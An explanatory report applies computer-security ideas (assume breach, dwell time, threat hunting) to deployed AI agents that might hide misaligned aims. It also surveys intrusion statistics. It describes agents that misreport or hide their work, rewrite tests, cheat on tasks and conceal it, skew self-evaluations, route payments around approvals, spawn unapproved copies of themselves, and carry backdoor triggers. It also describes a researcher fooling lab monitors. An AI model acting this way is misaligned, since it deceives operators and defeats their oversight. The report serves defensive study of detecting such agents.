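# Assuming Breach with Deployed AI Agents: How Long Covert Misalignment Could Go Undetected, and How Hunting Could Shorten It

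## Assume breach, dwell time and threat hunting in computer security

Assume breach is the computer security principle that an organisation should plan its defences and search its systems as if an adversary were already inside, whether or not there is evidence of one. Alongside it, security teams measure dwell time, the time from the start of a compromise to its detection, and practise threat hunting, the deliberate search for an adversary that has not triggered an alert. Defenders developed these methods against human adversaries such as criminals, foreign spies and disloyal staff.

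Companies now give AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, access to the same source code, documents and accounts that intruders target. If such an agent concealed aims its operators would reject, the operators would be in a position much like that of a firm with an undiscovered intruder. How far the comparison holds depends on what the security terms mean, and those terms were shaped by the problem of computer intrusion.

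### From the defended perimeter to "assume breach"

Older network defences relied on a perimeter. A firewall filtered traffic between an organisation's machines and the internet, and staff proved their identity when they logged in. After that, they faced few further checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guideline *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) explains that this let logged-in users reach a broad range of resources and let attackers who got past the perimeter move freely between machines. The perimeter had also become hard to define because organisations had added cloud services, remote offices and employees' own devices.

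*Defending a New Domain* (2010), written by William Lynn while he was US Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes how someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East in 2008. Malicious code from a foreign intelligence agency copied itself from the drive to a US Central Command network, then spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems, from which it could send data to servers under foreign control. Lynn concluded that some intrusions would always get past the military's boundary defenses, so it had to be able to hunt inside its own networks in addition to maintaining those defenses. The article also praises new systems for scanning traffic where military networks meet the internet.

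Debora Plunkett, who headed the division of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that protects national security networks, took the same position publicly that December. "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," Plunkett told a security forum, according to Fox News. Plunkett expected the most sophisticated adversaries to go unnoticed, and mentioned auditing as a way to hunt for them. Mike McConnell, a former head of the agency, went further at the same event, saying that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found intruders in every system of consequence. The news report gives no details of that inspection, and McConnell by then led the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, so the remark is better evidence of how officials thought than of how many networks held intruders.

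eWeek called this old advice, and Rash (2010) wrote in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that good security design already allowed for breaches. Microsoft dates its own "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009. The company defines it as limiting the trust placed in all applications, services, identities and networks, including internal ones, and treating them as already compromised. Microsoft says it made the change after seeing other organisations being breached despite all their efforts at prevention, and that no breach of its own services prompted it.

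At Microsoft, a red team attacks the company's live infrastructure with the methods of real adversaries, without warning the engineering and operations teams. A blue team has to detect the attack and respond as if it were genuine, and afterwards the two teams share everything they know. Because the red team knows when it got in, the company can measure exactly how long detection took, which is seldom possible with a real intrusion. Microsoft published a white paper on the practice in November 2014. About fifteen months later, Tom Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, asked customers to consider what assuming breach meant for their budgets, and whether they should spend more of their money on detecting and responding to breaches of their most valuable systems. According to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*, John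 Walton, a security manager for the company's Office 365 service, told a Sydney audience that another reason to move from "prevent breach" to "assume breach" was that attackers were turning to sophisticated insider attacks, which a perimeter does little to stop.

NIST's 2020 guideline, by Rose and colleagues, turned the assumption into a way of designing networks. The approach dates back at least to 2004, when the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a machine because of where it sits on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named it "zero trust". Rose and colleagues start from the premise that an attacker is present and that the organisation's own network deserves no more trust than any other. They explain the design by comparison with an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted.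 Zero trust shrinks that trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. Every request is checked for who is asking, from what device, and whether this user needs the resource, and approval for one resource does not carry over to another.

The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) lists "assume breach" by name among the principles of zero trust. Under this principle, defenders assume that an adversary "already has presence within the environment", so they both restrict access and search for intruders. They refuse access by default to limit what an intruder can do, and they log and inspect activity for signs that one is there. An organisation can be good at restriction and poor at search, or the reverse. Rose and colleagues write mostly about restriction, whereas dwell time and threat hunting concern search.

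Perimeter security remains in use. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to combine it with zero trust, and the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) describes zero trust as an addition to it. The NSA also warned in 2021 that administrators and defenders may tire of always assuming a breach, and that much of the benefit is lost when they do. This is a real difficulty, because they are supposed to keep assuming a breach even when they find no sign of one.

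### Dwell time, alerts and records

An alert is a notice from an automated rule or monitor that it has detected something it watches for, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. Alerts are reasons to investigate, and many turn out to have innocent causes. Records are the stored logs of activity on a system, such as who logged in, from where, which files they opened and which machines exchanged data. Log retention is how long an organisation keeps those records before deleting them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates intrusions, treats 90-day retention as standard but too short.

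An invented case shows how these fit together. On 2 March an intruder logs in to an engineering firm's network with a contractor's stolen password. The unfamiliar device triggers an alert under a detection rule, but the analyst on duty closes it because the contractor travels often. On 15 March the intruder logs in again briefly to check that the password still works, then does nothing for five weeks. On 20 April the intruder copies design files from a project the contractor doesn't belong to. No rule covers this, so there is no alert. On 31 May the system deletes the records of 2 March, including the closed alert, because the firm keeps records for only 90 days. On 10 June an employee searching the records for accounts that open files outside their owners' projects finds the copying, calls the contractor, and realises that somebody else has been using the account. By 13 June the firm has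 locked the intruder out.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | 2 March, first login with the stolen password | 10 June, the firm recognises an intruder | 100 days |
| Dwell time as the surviving records show it | 15 March, earliest login still on file | 10 June | 87 days |
| First theft to detection | 20 April, the copying of the design files | 10 June | 51 days |
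| Retention of the first login record | 2 March | 31 May, deletion | 90 days |
| Detection to removal | 10 June | 13 June, the firm locks the intruder out | 3 days |

Dwell time ends at detection, which requires someone to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. The alert of 2 March was correct, and if the analyst had phoned the contractor that evening, the dwell time would have been a few hours. But on 3 March the firm still did not know it had an intruder, so the alert did not count as detection. The dwell time ended when the firm detected the intruder, three days before the intruder was removed.

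The gap between 100 and 87 days comes entirely from retention. An investigator can date the start of a compromise only from evidence that still exists, so the measured figure may be too low if the earliest traces are gone. The firm also cannot tell how the intruder got in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in real cases, too, when an intrusion outlasts the retention period, the organisation cannot see the original point of entry or the full extent of what happened.

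The firm in the example found the intruder itself. Mandiant also counts cases in which an outside party tells the victim, and cases in which the attackers do so themselves, as extortionists must when they want a ransom. In those cases the length of the dwell time partly reflects when somebody else chose to speak, and says less about how well the victim was looking. (Actual dwell-time figures, and the intrusions missing from them, come later.)

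### Detection, hunting and incident response

Automated detection begins with an event, such as a login, a file transfer or a new program. Software checks the event against patterns that a person or a statistical model has already marked as suspicious, and it can do this millions of times a day at little cost. It cannot raise an alert about behaviour that nobody thought to describe and that the model does not classify as unusual. The theft of 20 April was of this kind. An organisation that investigates only when it receives an alert is practising alert-driven response, and in the example its investigations would have ended on 2 March.

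A threat hunt needs no triggering event. The hunter usually starts with a hypothesis about how an intruder might be working, then looks for the traces that this would leave. The Home Office's *Detecting the Unknown* (2020), a guide for British government departments, repeats a nickname for the practice, "Incident Response without the Incident", and defines it as a search for threats inside a network that have evaded the existing controls. NIST's catalogue of security controls has a similar entry, which Open Security Architecture's *RA-10 Threat Hunting* reproduces. The entry distinguishes hunting from firewalls and intrusion detection systems, and it lets each organisation decide how often to hunt. That choice affects dwell time, because a firm that hunts once a quarter can leave an intruder undetected for three months even if every hunt succeeds.

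Definitions of threat hunting differ in scope. Carnegie Mellon University's *Threat Hunting* (2023) includes searching for evidence that an organisation is about to become a target, whereas the Home Office limits the term to threats already inside. The broader definition matters for AI agents because an operator may want to discover an agent's hidden aims before it acts on them.

Incident response starts once a firm has good reason to believe there has been an intrusion, whether from an alert, a hunt or a call from the police. Responders work out what the intruder reached, how to remove them and what to restore. The boundaries of this term are also loose. Microsoft includes gathering evidence and sorting alerts in incident response, before working out the scope of the breach and evicting the adversary. For dwell time, the useful dividing line is the moment the firm discovers the intrusion.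 Automated detection and hunting can bring that moment forward, while a faster response limits the damage after it.

### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It may run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. It chooses each step based on the last one, often without a person approving it. A deployed agent works on real tasks and has access to real systems.

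Zero-trust guidance from Rose and colleagues already covers such programs, since it includes applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" whose requests a network must check. But an agent using its own account would pass any identity check because its identity is genuine. The same is true of the malicious employee in one of the NSA's examples, who logs in legitimately, so the network can only restrict and watch what they do.

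Misalignment is a mismatch between the aims an AI system pursues and the aims its developers or operators want it to pursue. This differs from a lack of skill. An agent asked to repair a program may be working competently towards the wrong aim if it instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. An agent's "aims" here are what its behaviour tends towards, and the term leaves open whether the agent experiences anything.

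A covertly misaligned agent pursues aims its operators would reject and hides this from them. It might do its assigned work well for months and act on those aims only rarely. Because the operator installed the agent and gave it its password, there is no break-in, like the stolen login of 2 March, to mark the start of its dwell time. Dwell time can instead run from deployment or from the first covert act, and a figure is hard to interpret unless the starting point is given.

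The chain of thought is the reasoning text that many current models write before they act or answer. Operators can store and read it, which gives them evidence that no investigator has about a human intruder. However, the text may be incomplete, and it may not reflect what produced the action. An agent's records also include transcripts of its conversations, tool calls, account use and network activity. Retention periods limit what investigators can examine, as they did at the engineering firm. If an operator deletes records after 90 days, investigators who start a hunt on the hundredth day of deployment cannot read those from the first ten.

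## What it means to assume that a deployed AI agent is misaligned

Assuming breach with a deployed AI agent means planning and searching as if at least one agent in use were covertly misaligned. Such an agent doesn't need to break in, and its logins are all valid, so investigators have to determine whether it used its access for the purposes its operators intended. That is harder to tell from a log than whether someone used a stolen password.

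The nearest existing idea in security is insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo written mostly at the AI testing company Apollo Research, defines it as authorised access combined with actions that do damage, whether intended or not, so a careless mistake counts. This report's assumption is narrower, because it concerns only agents that hide their aims.

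### Four ways an agent could come to be misaligned

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to maintain the software that pays its suppliers. The agent can read and change that software, and it keeps notes from one task to the next.

An agent's aims could have gone wrong in training. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and this may leave it with aims nobody intended, such as protecting its own continued use. For example, a retailer's agent might do good work for months, then quietly skew the results when asked to compare itself with a rival product. Because the aim is in the model, a fresh copy with empty notes would tend to do the same, and so would copies at other companies.

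An outsider could instead have tampered with the model before the retailer downloaded it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes models on public sharing sites that pass standard functional tests and behave badly only when a particular trigger appears. The retailer's agent might check every invoice properly except those containing a certain phrase. The developer's original model would treat those invoices like any others, so comparing the two models can expose the tampering. This case is the most like an ordinary intrusion, because someone outside the firm wants something. That person may also target the agent's memory. Chu warns that a planted document can change an agent's behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated task.

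An agent can also be aligned at first and become misaligned as it works. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to reduce late payments. Over several months, the agent comes to describe the finance team's approvals as an obstacle in its notes, and it begins to route payments around them and omit this from its reports. The behaviour stops if investigators clear the notes and starts again if they give the notes to a fresh copy of the agent. Chu calls this kind of gradual change alignment drift, and cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. Chu treats that figure as an order of magnitude at best, since real work may differ considerably from the simulated inputs.

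The remaining case is a rogue deployment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR is a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models. The retailer's agent might start extra copies of itself on the company's cloud account and leave them running after its task had ended. An inventory that compared running programs with approved agents would reveal them. The definition depends on whether humans know about and permit the agents, not on where the agents' aims came from, so a rogue deployment could follow from any of the other cases.

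A hunter who is wrong about the source of an agent's misalignment may apply the wrong remedy. Clearing the agent's notes does not remove aims that came from training, and replacing the model does little to remove aims that came from the notes if the new model reads them too.

### Open errors and ordinary cheating

Most trouble with agents fits none of these cases. An agent that deletes the wrong folder and reports the deletion has made an error without hiding it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, published on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. About 43% involve overeagerness and 17% destructive actions, while only 15 reports, or 0.4%, involve hidden backdoors. The reports are unverified, and an AI model sorted them into categories. Users can report only what they notice, so the low figure for backdoors is poor evidence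 that hidden misconduct is rare.

Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, is closer to the subject. An agent cheats when it satisfies the scoring system by a shortcut instead of doing the job. The security company Gray Swan tests for this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

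Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates include only the cheating that Gray Swan can recognise. An agent with hidden aims might have no reason to cheat in such scenarios and could score very well. Conversely, a model that cheats in half its runs is unreliable, but it may have no aim beyond finishing the task.

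Cheating can also involve concealment. The UK AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A Chinese account of the same study, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% and says the models did not always admit to cheating when asked. The institute cautioned that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which combine overreach with deception.

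These cases differ from covert misalignment in the purpose of the deception. A cheating agent hides a shortcut so that one task will look finished, whereas a covertly misaligned agent has an aim that outlasts the task. A single incident may fit either explanation, so investigators need to see what an agent does across many tasks. However, InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, though it does not show that the model has hidden aims.

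### A working assumption is not a belief

A security team can assume that an agent is misaligned for the purpose of a search without having the evidence it would need to justify believing it. The team may put the chance at one in fifty and still think a search worthwhile. The assumption is a reason to search, but it should not influence what the team concludes from what it finds. If hunters start to believe the assumption, they will read an odd log entry as proof, and their false-alarm rate will rise.

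Nothing could refute the assumption, because when a hunt finds nothing, defenders of the assumption can always reply that the agent is hiding well. Critics can fairly object to this, and it would be a serious fault in a factual claim. But a working assumption is a policy, and an organisation can drop it if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The hypotheses tested in a hunt can also be refuted. For example, complete records could refute the hypothesis that an agent read supplier bank details outside its assigned tasks in the past 90 days.

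Unsuccessful searches should also lower the team's estimate. Suppose the chance that an agent is misaligned is 2%, and a search has a sensitivity of 40%, meaning that it would find a misaligned agent four times in ten. If the search finds nothing, and the team clears every innocent agent it flags, the chance falls to

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98) ≈ 1.2%.

Repeating the search helps less if it misses the same agents each time. A dormant agent, which has not yet acted on its misaligned aims, leaves nothing incriminating in the records, so a hundred clean searches would do almost nothing to rule one out.

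The argument for adopting the policy has three premises: tests before release cannot rule out covert misalignment, deployed agents have enough access to do serious harm, and the resources spent on searching are a smaller loss than the harm from wrongly assuming an agent is aligned.

### Can tests before release rule it out?

Before release, developers and outside testers put a model in invented situations where it could misbehave and observe what it does. The results mean little if the model can tell a test from real work and behaves better in the test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that it increasingly affects tests for deception. In January 2026, Apollo tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much from the tests, according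 to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its judgements. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) compared models' decisions about war with and without a statement that researchers were testing alignment. With the statement, the probability of military success carried less weight, and for nine models the number of civilian victims replaced it as the most important factor. The paper adds that such comparisons cannot reveal a model's intentions. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that behaviour alone generally cannot distinguish an aligned agent from one that complies only under test conditions. More tests do not solve this if they all share features that real work lacks.

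*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) gives a good reply to this. A model may suspect a test simply because the task has high stakes. It will then be just as suspicious of the same task in deployment and should behave the same way, so the test is still a fair guide. But this reply depends on the tasks being the same, and the case study notes that many of the risks it tests for arise in tasks that models probably do not yet perform. An agent that works somewhere for months may also find evidence that its actions have real effects.

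Another objection is that the worrying results are unreliable. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may misbehave in tests to please the researchers. If that is right, people who have relied on such results should lower their estimate of how common hidden aims are. But clean results would be unreliable too, because a model that responds to what it thinks researchers want could also behave well in tests for that reason.

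Chu makes the much stronger claim that no evaluation before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat", Chu's name for an agent whose training left it with subtly wrong goals. The reason given is that such an agent "by definition" behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment. The claim is true only because of this definition. A misaligned model that a test catches no longer counts as an agentic insider threat, so the claim would hold however many misaligned models the tests caught. It therefore doesn't help an operator estimate the share of misaligned models that get through, which is the number that matters.

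Chu's recommendations are also more hopeful than the claim. For hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger, Chu recommends studying the model's internal workings, which a developer can do before release. Chu also says that the burden of detection should shift to run-time monitoring, but concedes that monitoring cannot detect such behaviour until the trigger appears. The defensible version of the premise is that tests reduce the chance of covert misalignment by an amount nobody has measured well.

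### Aims that spread after release

Even a perfect test would describe the model only as it was when tested, and misaligned aims may appear later and spread between agents. An agent might form a bad aim only when it receives an unusually ambitious real task, of a kind that no tester thought of. If the aim is long-term, the agent has a reason to enlist others, since their help would make success more likely. It could influence them through shared code, stored notes or messages. It might also pass on a tendency without planning to, because models tend to continue patterns in their input. An agent that becomes misaligned after deployment does not have to deceive its developers throughout training and testing, so it could become dangerous at a lower level of ability than one whose deception began in training.

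Chu's survey reports experimental evidence that bad behaviour can spread this way. In one study, a malicious image given to one agent spread through ordinary messages until it had subverted more than a million others. But an attacker designed that image, so the experiment doesn't show whether harmful aims would arise and spread unprompted. xAI's chatbot Grok had no deliberate attacker when, for a time, it often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X as the trait spread through public posts. Everyone could see that trait, unlike an aim that agents pass on in secret.

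There are two main reasons for doubt. Most models keep nothing between tasks except what operators store for them, so an aim has to survive in notes, code or messages that defenders can read. Models in the first half of 2026 were also poor at long, stealthy plans. Neither reason is permanent, because companies are giving agents more memory and newer models plan better. For a hunter, this means that a clean audit goes out of date, and that finding one misaligned agent is a reason to examine every agent that shared its notes.

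### Do deployed agents have enough access to matter?

Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the US Department of War's classified networks. The department's platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. An agent may be able to do more than its list of permissions suggests. Chu points out that a series of authorised steps can add up to something that nobody meant to authorise.

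Many other agents have very little access, and an agent that can only tell customers a shop's opening hours hardly merits a hunt. The premise therefore has to be judged separately for each agent. An agent with access also won't necessarily cause harm, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in artificial tests may not carry over to deployment.

METR has made the most direct assessment of what deployed agents could do with their access. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it studied whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored agents. METR published its findings in May.

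METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on agents' means and motives. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. When facing hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

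On opportunity, the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR judged that a model would find it very hard to do what the researcher did, because models working on hard tasks plan in a chain of thought that monitors can read.

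It concluded overall that agents at the four developers plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR did not report that any rogue deployment had happened. The reassuring part of the conclusion depends on the company investigating, so it offers less comfort to an organisation that practises alert-driven response, where an investigation might never start.

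The terms of the study limit the conclusions it can support. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and redact what they had shared. METR says it sometimes refrained from unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it stands by its conclusions. The findings also date from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Developers have released stronger models since, and in July OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test, a case that a later section examines.

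### Does searching cost less than being wrong?

A search pays for itself, on average, when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the agent is misaligned, *s* is the search's sensitivity, *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the search, including the hours spent on false alarms. Suppose a year of searching costs $200,000 and has a sensitivity of 40%. If a misaligned agent could cause a preventable loss of $50 million, the search is worthwhile when *p* is above 1%. If the loss would be only $500,000, the search could not pay for itself even if the agent were certain to be misaligned.

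Nobody knows *p*, and a large enough *L* will seem to justify any search, however small the chance. But the formula still limits spending. Someone who puts *p* at one in a thousand should refuse the $200,000 search but accept an equally sensitive one that costs less than $20,000. People who disagree about *p* can at least calculate how much their disagreement changes what they should be willing to spend.

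An operator might also get more safety for the same money by taking access away. Removing a permission that an agent does not need is usually cheaper than watching how the agent uses it, so the case for searching is strongest for the access that the work requires. Hunters will also come across errors and ordinary cheating that the operator would want to know about anyway. For a dormant agent, *s* is close to zero when hunters look only at records, so by the formula such a search is not worthwhile however large the possible loss, and hunters would have to test the agent itself.

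### Two starting points for dwell time

Because there is no break-in to count from, the dwell time of a covertly misaligned agent can be measured either from the day the operator deployed it or from the day of its first covert act.

Suppose the retailer deploys its agent on 1 March. The agent first skews a result on 1 September, and a hunter discovers this on 1 October. Its dwell time is 214 days from deployment and 30 days from the first covert act. The retailer wrongly trusted the agent for all 214 days, and an alignment audit could in principle have shortened that period at any point. The records contained something to find only in the last 30 days, so the shorter figure is the fairer measure of monitors and of hunters who work from records.

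Either figure can mislead on its own. If the retailer had found the agent in August, before it acted, there would have been no dwell time from the first covert act, so a team that reported only that measure would leave every dormant agent out of its statistics. A team that counted only from deployment would blame its record searches for missing the agent during six months when they could have found nothing.

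The two dates also mean slightly different things in each of the four cases.

| Case | Dwell time from deployment | Dwell time from the first covert act |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims from training | Starts when the operator puts that model to work, and starts again if a new model replaces it | Starts with the first act that the hidden aims explain |
| Tampering by an outsider | Starts at deployment, or at the tampering if that came later | Starts with the first act that serves the outsider |
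| Aims acquired during deployment | Starts at deployment, so it includes a period when the agent was sound | Starts with the first covert act after the aims changed |
| Rogue deployment | Starts when the unapproved agents begin to run | Starts at the same moment, if another agent launched them covertly |

If an agent acquired its aims during deployment, the compromise began between the two dates, and there may be no record of when. Deleted records can also make the first covert act look later than it was, as happened with the first login at the engineering firm.

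## How long human intruders stay hidden, and what the figures leave out

Dwell time is easier to measure for human intruders than for deployed AI agents, because human intruders usually have to break in. M-Trends gives the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases for every year since 2011.

For 2025, Mandiant reports that intruders stayed hidden for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, so half of these intrusions came to light within about two weeks. Kutscher gives the full distribution, in which 27% of cases lasted between one and six months and 6% lasted more than a year.

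Espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime, each had a median dwell time of 122 days, far above the overall median of 14. Mandiant thinks these cases largely explain why the overall median rose from 11 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The median can therefore rise when the mix of intruders changes, even if defenders haven't got worse.

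In announcing the figures, Kutscher offered a different explanation, that attackers are probably getting better at evading defences. This may be true of some attackers. But victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43%, and the median for those cases fell slightly, from 10 days to 9. For intrusions that victims heard about from someone else, the median rose from 11 days to 25. That looks more like a growing minority of well-hidden intruders than a general decline in detection.

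Mandiant counts a discovery as internal if the organisation makes it independently, which includes responding to an automated alert or to an employee who reports something odd, so the 52% is not a measure of threat hunting. Another 34% of victims heard from an outside body such as the police or a security company, and the remaining 14% heard from the attackers.

### The fall since 2011

The table shows the median dwell time in days. Mandiant did not split it by who made the discovery until 2015.

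| Year | All cases | Victim found the intruder | Victim heard from outside | Share of cases the victim found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
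| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The spread of ransomware probably explains part of the thirtyfold fall in the first column. A ransomware gang encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them, so like other extortionists it often ends its dwell time by revealing itself. According to Kutscher, the attackers themselves revealed 44% of ransomware intrusions in 2025, after a median of five days. The median for all ransomware cases was nine days, and none lasted more than a year. As this kind of crime spread, it would have added many short cases to Mandiant's files and lowered the median, even if nobody was finding hidden intruders any sooner.

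The size of this effect is uncertain because the yearly medians do not separate ransomware from other cases, but it is small today. Ransomware accounted for only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and 40.5% of the other intrusions came to light within a week, compared with 41.5% of all intrusions. Some of those other intrusions also end with an announcement, because thieves who threaten to publish stolen data have to contact their victims. Extortion of every kind made up 23% of cases.

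Detection has probably improved as well. When victims found the intruder themselves, the median time the intruder stayed hidden fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025, and ransom notes can't directly explain that drop. Faster attackers might explain some of it, because an intruder who does a lot in the first week gives defenders more to notice.

The share of intrusions lasting more than a year also fell, from 19% of Mandiant's cases in 2018 to 6% in 2025. This could mean that long intrusions became rarer, or only that short ones became more common. Percentages alone can't rule out the second explanation, but it would take a very large increase in short cases to produce the whole drop. For example, if Mandiant had 100 cases in 2018, 19 of them long, and the number of long cases never changed, the total would have to reach about 317 for their share to fall to 6%, with every additional case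 a short one.

### Intrusions that last for years

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing remote access to a system. Its main user in Mandiant's cases is a suspected Chinese espionage group that Google tracks as UNC6201. The mean dwell time in BRICKSTORM cases was 393 days. That is much longer than the medians of 14 and 122 days, though it isn't strictly comparable with them because a few very long intrusions can raise a mean. The group favoured network appliances that cannot run the monitoring software found on ordinary computers, and it used valid credentials, so much of its activity resembled routine administration.

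UNC1549, a suspected Iranian espionage group, stayed even longer in some networks. Mandiant investigated several of the group's intrusions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2025, and found that it had kept its access for anywhere from months to more than two years before anyone discovered it. The group targets the aerospace and defence industries, often through their suppliers. In one case it used stolen credentials to log in to a virtual desktop that the victim had set up for an outside vendor.

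Kutscher describes two more espionage campaigns in which some intrusions lasted for years. In one, a suspected state group removed traces of its activity, and the victims' limited logging helped it stay hidden. In all four campaigns, the intruders posed as legitimate users, so their victims had few alerts to respond to.

### Why other companies report different numbers

*Nowhere, man* (2026), from the British security company Sophos, reports a much shorter dwell time than Mandiant does, with a median of three days across 661 cases handled between November 2024 and October 2025. More than two-thirds of the cases came from customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring, and these had a median of two days. The median was five days for organisations that called in its incident responders, or six if ransomware is left out. Also, 84% of the clients employed fewer than 1,000 people, and few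 spy agencies are likely to spend a year inside a company that small.

Sophos (2025) announced that dwell time was "down to just 2 days". SecurityBrief UK reported that the previous median had been four days, and that the drop came from including the monitored customers in the analysis. A reader who saw only the two medians might have concluded that defenders everywhere had become twice as fast.

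A short dwell time also doesn't necessarily mean that the defence worked. Many of the intruders in the newer Sophos cases had already taken what they wanted before anyone noticed them. Data theft took place about 79 hours after an attack began, and detection followed less than two hours later.

IBM reports far longer times. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the latest edition of IBM's yearly study, which draws on interviews tied to 602 breached organisations. The average breach lasted 247 days, with 183 days to identify it and 64 to contain it. Only the 183 days can be compared with dwell time, because containment comes after detection. That figure is again a mean, so very long cases pull it up.

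The study also covers breaches that involve no intruder. The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), attributes 26% of breaches to human error and 23% to IT failures. If an employee accidentally leaves a customer database open to the public, the months before anyone notices count towards the average.

These differences don't fully explain the gap. In IBM's 2025 edition, breaches that the attackers disclosed took an average of 183 days to identify, whereas Mandiant's median for such cases was seven days. Even breaches that began with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic until it stops working, took an average of 178 days, although a company would notice that its website had stopped working much sooner. IBM may often be counting the days until the organisation realises that data was exposed, which can be long after the first sign of trouble.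 IBM's figures also come from interviews, while Mandiant's investigators reconstruct events from the evidence left on a system.

IBM's average time to identify a breach varies little by cause, from 162 days for mistakes by insiders to 196 for attacks through a supplier, with malicious insiders at 194. Mandiant's medians differ much more, at 9 days for ransomware and 122 for espionage. Separate figures for each kind of intruder are more useful than an average over all breaches for estimating how long a careful adversary can hide.

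### What the statistics miss

These datasets contain only intrusions that somebody discovered. An intruder who was still hidden at the end of 2025 does not appear in Mandiant's figures for that year, and one who copied files and left unnoticed may never appear in any year's figures. Sophos' investigators often see intruders enter quietly, take data and leave without contacting the victim, but they see only the cases that somebody eventually noticed, and nobody knows how many others there were.

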